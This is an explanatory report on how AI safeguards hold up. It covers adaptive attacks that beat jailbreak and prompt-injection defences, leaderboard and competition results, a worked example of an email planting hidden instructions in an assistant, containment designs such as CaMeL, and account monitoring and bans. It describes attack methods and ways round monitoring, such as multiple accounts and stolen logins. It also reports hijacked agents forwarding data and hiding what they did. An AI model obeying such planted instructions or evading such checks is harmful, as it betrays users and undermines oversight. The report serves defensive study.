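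The researchers used four families of attack, each of which repeatedly tries prompts, scores the results, and uses the scores to write better prompts. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find which changes in wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that work. In search-based attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising prompts. The fourth family is human red teaming, for which the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In the cases used to compare the search-based attack with human red teaming, the search-based attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

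Two of the defences were designed mainly against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the user's prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Most of the other defences were meant to stop prompt injection and did little better. The most resistant of the filters, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

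The original tests had misled people because they were static. Researchers had used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that had little computing power and weren't adapted to the defence being tested. Many had also trained or tuned their defences on similar attacks. Static tests show whether a defence stops known attacks, but real attackers look for ones it doesn't stop. Meta SecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test and 96% of those designed to beat it.

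The implications for the systems that protect leading models are less clear. Four of the 12 defences are separate filters, the same basic arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI use. One, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product, and the search-based attack beat it more than 90% of the time in prompt-injection tests. The other three rely on small classifiers derived from BERT, a much older and weaker kind of language model. Neither generation of Constitutional Classifiers was among the 12.

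The automated attackers also had help that a real service wouldn't give them. When they attacked a filter, they could see how confident it was that a prompt was malicious, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. They also had plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was to break. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

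### What it costs to break a deployed system

AISI tests the safeguards of leading companies and measures how hard they are to break. It broke every system it tested, but the expert effort required rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two models released six months apart.

Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Anthropic found that certain jailbreaks reduced a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to as little as 32%. But the universal jailbreaks that AISI found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so developers can't rely on this loss for protection.

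The 40-fold difference comes from comparing only two models on biological misuse, which is one of the areas companies defend best. AISI saw much less progress elsewhere. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and a model that was hard to break on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

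More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. According to AISI, the effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI likewise attributes the gains in robustness to investment in engineering. This is encouraging because companies with weak safeguards could improve them, although safeguards won't automatically improve as models do.

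In February 2026 AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for classifiers in use at Anthropic and OpenAI. On questions about biological misuse, the jailbreaks scored an average of 68% against Anthropic's safeguards and 76% against OpenAI's, and the attacks cost about $330 and $210 respectively. Both companies developed countermeasures.

These prices cover running the attack but not developing it. AISI spent months on the research, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. The attack also required 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's, which AISI made from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered the classifiers that often would probably be banned. AISI therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many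 requests, since improving the classifier alone may not be enough. An automated attack can also find a new jailbreak after the company blocks the old one.

AISI doesn't specify which generation of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked, so the result is not clear evidence against the second.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

Until 2026, companies' safeguards were hard to compare because each company tested its own differently. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *AI Security Leaderboard* by running identical attacks on the leading models of four companies. The researchers work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California.

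The researchers began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Attackers often combine several techniques in one prompt, and these 67 can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tested the combinations on 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

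Testing every combination on the full set of requests would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then tested the remaining combinations on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in an area, or 54 out of 72. This standard is less strict than the one in Anthropic's early contests, where a jailbreak had to work on every question.

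The results were extremely uneven. The cost estimates come from Timm and colleagues and from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
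| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area. For cyber requests alone, finding a universal combination by random search would cost an estimated $24.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 estimates the least that someone would probably have to spend to break the two strongest models with the same random search, assuming there is a universal jailbreak for the search to find. The researchers did not break either model. They inferred the minimum statistically from their failed attempts. By the same general reasoning, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations would. A method other than random search could cost much less.

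The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real prices. The researchers used automated graders. In a sample that humans had checked, these graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct.

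FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that people can't reliably get dangerous help from it using any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks. The standard is deliberately low, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. If a model fails, attackers can break it with methods that other companies already know how to stop.

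Patching one area at a time is not enough to meet the standard. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues point out that attackers can switch models, so a terrorist whom Claude refuses to help can try Grok. For any task that all four models can do, the public therefore gets roughly the protection of the model with the weakest safeguards. The stronger safeguards of Claude and GPT matter most for tasks that only the most capable models can do.

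### A model that both passed and failed

A few days after FAR.AI published its leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the two. Penligent, a security company, credits AISI with the discovery in its summary of OpenAI's system card.

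Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a similar result for the previous model, GPT-5.5, for which AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 but found no universal jailbreak.

The main explanation is that FAR.AI used only static attacks. Its software sent each combination of techniques, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, and never changed it in response to the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are expensive to run at scale, though they acknowledge that such attacks work especially well against the most robust models. Human experts do adapt their attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol can resist all 1,500 prepared combinations and still be jailbroken by an expert who studies its refusals.

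The tests also differed in setting. FAR.AI tested the models as chatbots, without tools, while AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. Timing may have mattered too, since OpenAI published the system card on July 9, 2026, and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13. If Penligent is right about where the report came from, OpenAI could have blocked the jailbreak before FAR.AI began. OpenAI states that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again.

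### Newer models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training of the model itself. Sol's complete system had nevertheless resisted everything FAR.AI tried, which suggests that Sol depended heavily on the classifiers around it.

A company's score on its own set of jailbreaks is open to Nasr and colleagues' objection, because the company may have trained the model on similar attacks. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra, commissioned outside testing and checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked. It concludes that Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long conversations.

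A newer model is not always better than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests on a given subject. In OpenAI's tests without the classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biological requests, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can be broken, and that an attacker of the same skill would need no more effort than the testers used. When attacks fail, the most a test can do, as Nasr and colleagues put it, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much confidence in the safeguard that result justifies depends on how hard the testers tried, what they knew about the defence and whether they could adapt.

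By this standard, FAR.AI's results are strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had poor safeguards in July 2026, and moderate evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could stop people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. The results provide hardly any evidence about whether safeguards could stop a skilled attacker with a few weeks to work.

Published tests probably also understate how often safeguards fail, because many of the people who break them aren't free to say so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a proper way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies require researchers to sign agreements that stop them from publishing what they find, even after the company has fixed the flaw. The companies also judge how serious each jailbreak is, and they have an interest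 in playing it down. Gleave has an interest too, since FAR.AI tests models for several developers, but the companies themselves set the terms he objects to.

Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. It has also published a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which partly meets its earlier call for a shared standard.

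Other developers have done less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

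## Experiments on prompt injection

The user of a model is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection, which changes which safeguards can help. A company can ban a customer who keeps asking for malware, but it can't ban a stranger who attacks one of its customers by email. Researchers often call an attack through outside material "indirect" prompt injection, and a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection.

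### How a planted instruction takes effect

Suppose Ana runs a small business and has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox, read her messages and send new ones. She asks it to find the latest invoice and email Ben, her accountant, the amount due.

The assistant's software builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and Ana's request. The model responds with a command to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the text of the emails it finds to the same prompt. One of these emails, sent by an attacker, looks like an ordinary invoice but contains an instruction in white text on a white background to forward Ana's bank statements to an outside address and not to mention it. Ana can't see this instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the prompt.

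If the model then writes a command to forward the statements, the software carries it out, as it would any other command from the model. The attacker gets the statements without learning Ana's password. He could try to use the assistant's other powers in the same way, so if it can make payments, she is exposed to theft as well.

The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts which token comes next, so it can't simply mark the attacker's line as data. A developer can put labels around the email, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model give less weight to labelled text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so every time.

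### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. A badly written website might look up a customer by inserting the visitor's input into a half-finished SQL command. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database runs it.

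Parameterised queries fix this flaw completely. The website sends the database a fixed command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database never treats that text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous because developers then expect a similar fix. A language model has no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised SQL query reserves for data, so prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

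A developer who uses parameterised queries can stop worrying about what visitors type, but David C advises developers of AI systems to assume that some injections will succeed, and to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. He also recommends a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to send email from Ana's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either. The rule would protect Ana's bank statements, but it would also stop the assistant from emailing Ben.

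Most developers have wanted to keep such abilities and make injections less likely to work. They have tried screening incoming text and training the model to rank instructions by source.

### Warnings and detectors

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 cases in which an attacker tried to make an agent take a harmful action or steal the user's data. Three were detectors. Four changed the text the model received, for example by warning it to ignore commands in outside material or by repeating the user's request after that material. The last retrained the model on examples of attacks to resist.

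Several of these defences looked useful against ordinary injections. On an agent built from the small open-weight model Vicuna-7B, injections worked 56% of the time with no defence and 12% of the time after retraining. Zhan and colleagues then adapted their attack to each defence. They used a program to search for strings of characters that made the model more likely to follow the planted instruction. Where the defence was a detector, the search also looked for strings that made the detector more likely to pass the instruction. Every defence failed more than half the time against the adapted attacks. One detector that had caught 61% of the original injections caught only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on an agent built from Llama 3.

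Products in use today may do better. Both models were small, and the attackers could see the inner workings of the model and the defence, which outsiders can't see with Claude or GPT. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, and they acknowledge that a combination might be stronger. But the models' small size can't fully explain the results, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later beat most of the newer injection defences they tried.

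Anthropic's tests of its browser extension show that safeguards around a model can help against prompt injection. An automated attacker that combined techniques known to work succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with Anthropic's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. Because the attacker was Anthropic's own and relied on known techniques, the results provide less evidence about new techniques.

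A detector can also stop an attack but keep the agent from finishing the user's task. If it discards the attacker's invoice, it may also discard the amount Ana asked for. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of the detector PromptGuard by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of the users' tasks.

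### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers also train models to put the developer's instructions first, the user's next, and anything in an email or web page last. This training requires more examples of attacks than human testers can write. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, that the company built to supply them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and still completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

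GPT-Red's attacks on the older model GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, while human testers succeeded in 13%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it harder to hijack, however. The researchers in Help Net Security's report used two attack programs on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The test was small and used tasks chosen because they were easy to attack, but the larger collection also produced the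 weaker defence in two of the researchers' three other comparisons.

The researchers' explanation is that an attack program tends to find one trick and reword it thousands of times. Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward for using a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request, a check that forwarding Ana's bank statements would fail. After this training, off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

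### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has run several large public competitions in prompt injection with AISI and the main developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Participants tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) worked, and every model failed at least once in every kind of task.

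Indirect attacks, which come through outside material, succeeded much more often than direct attacks by the user. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, though a participant could make several attempts in a session. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Gray Swan and AISI then replayed the best attacks on 19 models. Against most models, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the tasks with a single try and on nearly all of them with 10 to 100 tries.

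*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that focused on indirect attacks. To make the test more realistic, nearly all of the scenarios also required the agent's final answer to hide what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks for her urgent emails, and a fake marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so she misses the deadline.

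The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 worked. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants were still finding attacks that worked when the competition ended.

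The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal writing to Ana would have to guess what she might ask her assistant and what tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better. GPT-Red's results suggest that the participants were not the strongest possible attackers either.

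Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and replayed them on the others. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks worked on each of the other models. Attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model runs Ana's assistant could start with attacks that work on the strongest ones.

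Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the form companies sell them. The results should be a better guide to the risk in real products than those of the earlier competitions, which used simulated settings.

### One attempt and many

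An agent that resists 99.5% of injections can still be unsafe to trust with bank statements, because attackers can send the same email to thousands of people or keep trying the same person. Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) give success rates for both one attempt and many. The table compares these with the rate expected if every attempt were independent and equally likely to work.

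| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
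| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Repeated attempts help the attacker in every row, but less than the simple formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

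The table also shows how much the success rate depends on the quality of the attack. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where many participants were still experimenting, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The success rate per attempt against the same model was 2.5% when the researchers replayed successful attacks collected from all the models, and 4.7% for Gray Swan's strongest attacks.

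An agent's vulnerability also depends on its tools. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers' success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1% with added safeguards, down from 78.6% without them.

Newer models are harder to attack. On the benchmark in Schneier's post, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose situations at random.

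OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks had a success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol, so the two tests must differ in their attacks or settings, and Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

Astra improved much more on OpenAI's own test than on Gray Swan's. On OpenAI's automated attacks, the failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, and the reduction is similar when converted to a rate per attempt. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the attacker in its own test, so some of the larger gain may be specific to GPT-Red. The two kinds of test can also rank models differently.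 TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol on OpenAI's indirect attacks, whereas they did worse on the benchmark in Anthropic's card.

Gray Swan's benchmark is also static. It replays attacks that people wrote against earlier models, so an attacker who studied Astra or Opus 5 directly would probably succeed more often than the replayed attacks did.

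### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can instead design the software so that a successful injection achieves little. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, explains how the parts fit together.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planner sees only the user's request, which the system trusts. The reader handles outside text, but it can't call tools or give the planner instructions. An ordinary program called an interpreter stands between them and carries out the plan. Ana's request would go through these steps:

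1. The planner reads Ana's request and writes a short program: find the latest invoice, extract the amount due, look up Ben's address in Ana's contacts and send him the amount.
2. The interpreter finds the attacker's email and passes it to the reader, with a request for the amount due.
3. The reader returns an amount. The interpreter stores it with a tag that records where it came from and who is allowed to see it.
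4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the message, the recipient and their tags against a policy, which either allows or denies the action.

The hidden line about bank statements reaches only the reader. It might deceive the reader completely, but the plan has no step that searches for bank statements, and the reader cannot add one. Unlike training, this design guarantees protection however persuasive the attacker's wording is, so further attempts would fail for the same reason.

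The attacker can still affect the amount. If the reader returns £9,000 instead of £900, the plan runs as written and Ben gets the wrong figure. CaMeL's tags are meant to limit this sort of harm. A policy could let the assistant report a number from a stranger's email but not pay that amount without Ana's approval. It could also block any message whose recipient's address came from an outside email. But somebody has to write these policies, and a careless one would let harmful actions through.

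Sandboxing, a more common precaution, restricts which files and services a program can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this doesn't help much once email is a permitted service, since an agent hijacked by prompt injection can put the stolen data in a plausible message. CaMeL also checks where the data came from and where it is going. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that the planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to check in advance where information will flow.

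CaMeL's main drawback is that the assistant can no longer do some tasks. If Ana says "do whatever the organiser's email asks", the planner would have to read the email to write the steps, and CaMeL doesn't allow that. A strict policy will also block some harmless actions, such as replying to a new customer whose address appears only in her message. These restrictions might hardly affect an office that uses an agent for the same few routines, but they would constantly get in the way of people who want a general assistant to look after their inbox.

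Some limits that appear to be built into a system's design still depend on the model following instructions. OpenAI's policy for Astra requires the user's approval before certain messages and purchases. The model receives this policy as instructions, so an injection that makes it ignore its other instructions might make it ignore these too. A check in the surrounding software would not have this weakness.

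### Attacks on agents in use

OpenAI has described a successful attack on a working agent, an AI system made by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and let it practise on a simulation. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and reported in July 2026 that new safeguards were being tested.

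The practice runs matter because an attacker with a good simulation can refine an attack there and send the victim only the finished version. An outside attacker usually gets little feedback from a victim's agent, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because they may reveal someone refining an attack. The price of $0.50 was the lowest the system allowed. That limit held against a very strong attacker, but it was too low to protect an expensive item.

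Researchers have also broken more widely used products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

Outside researchers' tests, people are also planting malicious instructions where real agents will find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills (packaged instructions that users add to an agent) that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a similar attack on the agent, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. These figures don't measure how many agents obeyed, and Ox sells protection against such attacks.

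### Can design contain a flaw that training can't remove?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The results for Opus 5 and Astra show that a model can become very hard to fool, but they don't refute either assessment.

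Supporters of containment claim that the software around a model can block attacks that fool the model. Microsoft's FIDES design, for example, controls how information flows through an agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection "deterministically", or by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. The supporters' claim can be true even if an attacker can always fool the model that reads Ana's email, because the software could still prevent the model from sending her bank statements to anyone.

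Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also conclude that training alone is not enough and call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. In their deadline scenario, a policy could stop the agent from marking messages as read while it handles a stranger's email. It would be much harder to guarantee an accurate summary, because a summary has to depend on what the emails say.

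Containment therefore works best against theft, unauthorised payments and destroyed files, which are the most serious harms and the easiest to describe in a rule. It is less effective against false information, and it gives little protection to users who insist on an agent that can read anything and act on what it reads. Their safety depends on how often the model resists injected instructions. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

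Companies may not take that advice in time. SQL injection had been publicly known since the late 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL and few were protected. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for injection. This time they would have no equivalent of the parameterised query to fix the problem afterwards, and making an agent safe could mean removing abilities that customers already rely on.

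## Safeguards in live use, and the models they do not cover

Testers usually have permission to attack a model for as long as they like. Ordinary customers don't, and the company that hosts the model can close their accounts or withhold the model's riskiest abilities from them. Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer do either.

### After a request meets the filter

Anthropic says that when a cyber classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Hosting companies also keep logs, which software and human reviewers check for patterns that no single message would reveal. Checking logs later can't undo a harmful answer, but it can allow the company to close the account before its owner finishes a long attack.

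When a company learns of a new jailbreak, it can also search its logs of past conversations for other people who used the same method. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy has "real costs" with customers.

A simple formula shows how much bans can help. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. An attempt can succeed, with chance *p*, or fail and lead to a ban, with chance (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise it fails without consequences, and the attacker is back where he started. He continues until he succeeds or loses the account, so his chance of succeeding first is

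*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, his chance of succeeding before the company bans his account is about 9%. Without bans, he would almost certainly succeed if he kept trying for long enough. But if he can open ten accounts, his chance of at least one success rises to about 62%. Even if the company banned every account after its first failed attempt, ten accounts would give him a chance of nearly 10%.

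No company could ban people after a single refusal without losing many of its heaviest legitimate users, because classifiers also block harmless requests. Even if they wrongly refused only 0.05% of harmless requests, as on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a customer who sent 2,000 would have about a 63% chance of at least one refusal, if the errors were independent. Reviewers therefore have to wait for stronger evidence, which gives attackers more attempts.

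The difficulty of getting a new account therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitoring. Identity checks make it harder to get one, but an attacker can avoid them by buying access from a reseller or stealing a customer's login. A stolen account also has a history of innocent use, and a reseller may mix many people's requests in one account, which makes any one person's pattern harder to see.

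The formula also assumes that the attacker fails visibly before he succeeds. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may give the company little warning. Monitoring then helps mainly by limiting how long he can use the method.

Monitoring catches serious misuse, including an espionage campaign that Anthropic found on its own service in 2025. But a company's count of banned accounts can't include the misuse it missed, and the count may rise because misuse has increased or because detection has improved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. These reports are evidence that dangerous people try to get round safeguards, but not of how often companies stop them.

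A banned user can also move to another company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement. Outside researchers have more difficulty sharing such information, because a confidentiality agreement with one company may prevent them from warning another about a jailbreak that works on both. In July 2026 academics released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

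### Who gets the riskier abilities

Vetted access lets a company treat a penetration tester (someone who breaks into a system with its owner's permission) differently from a criminal who sends the same request. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, according to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, went to a small number of Glasswing partners in June.

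The restrictions on Fable 5 indicate which abilities a company might reserve for vetted users. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups.

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading security software, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
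| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin". A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so the company sets the boundary well within the range of harmless requests. If a jailbreak then gets a request slightly past the boundary, the model's answer will usually be harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public, knowing that the extra blocking would frustrate users.

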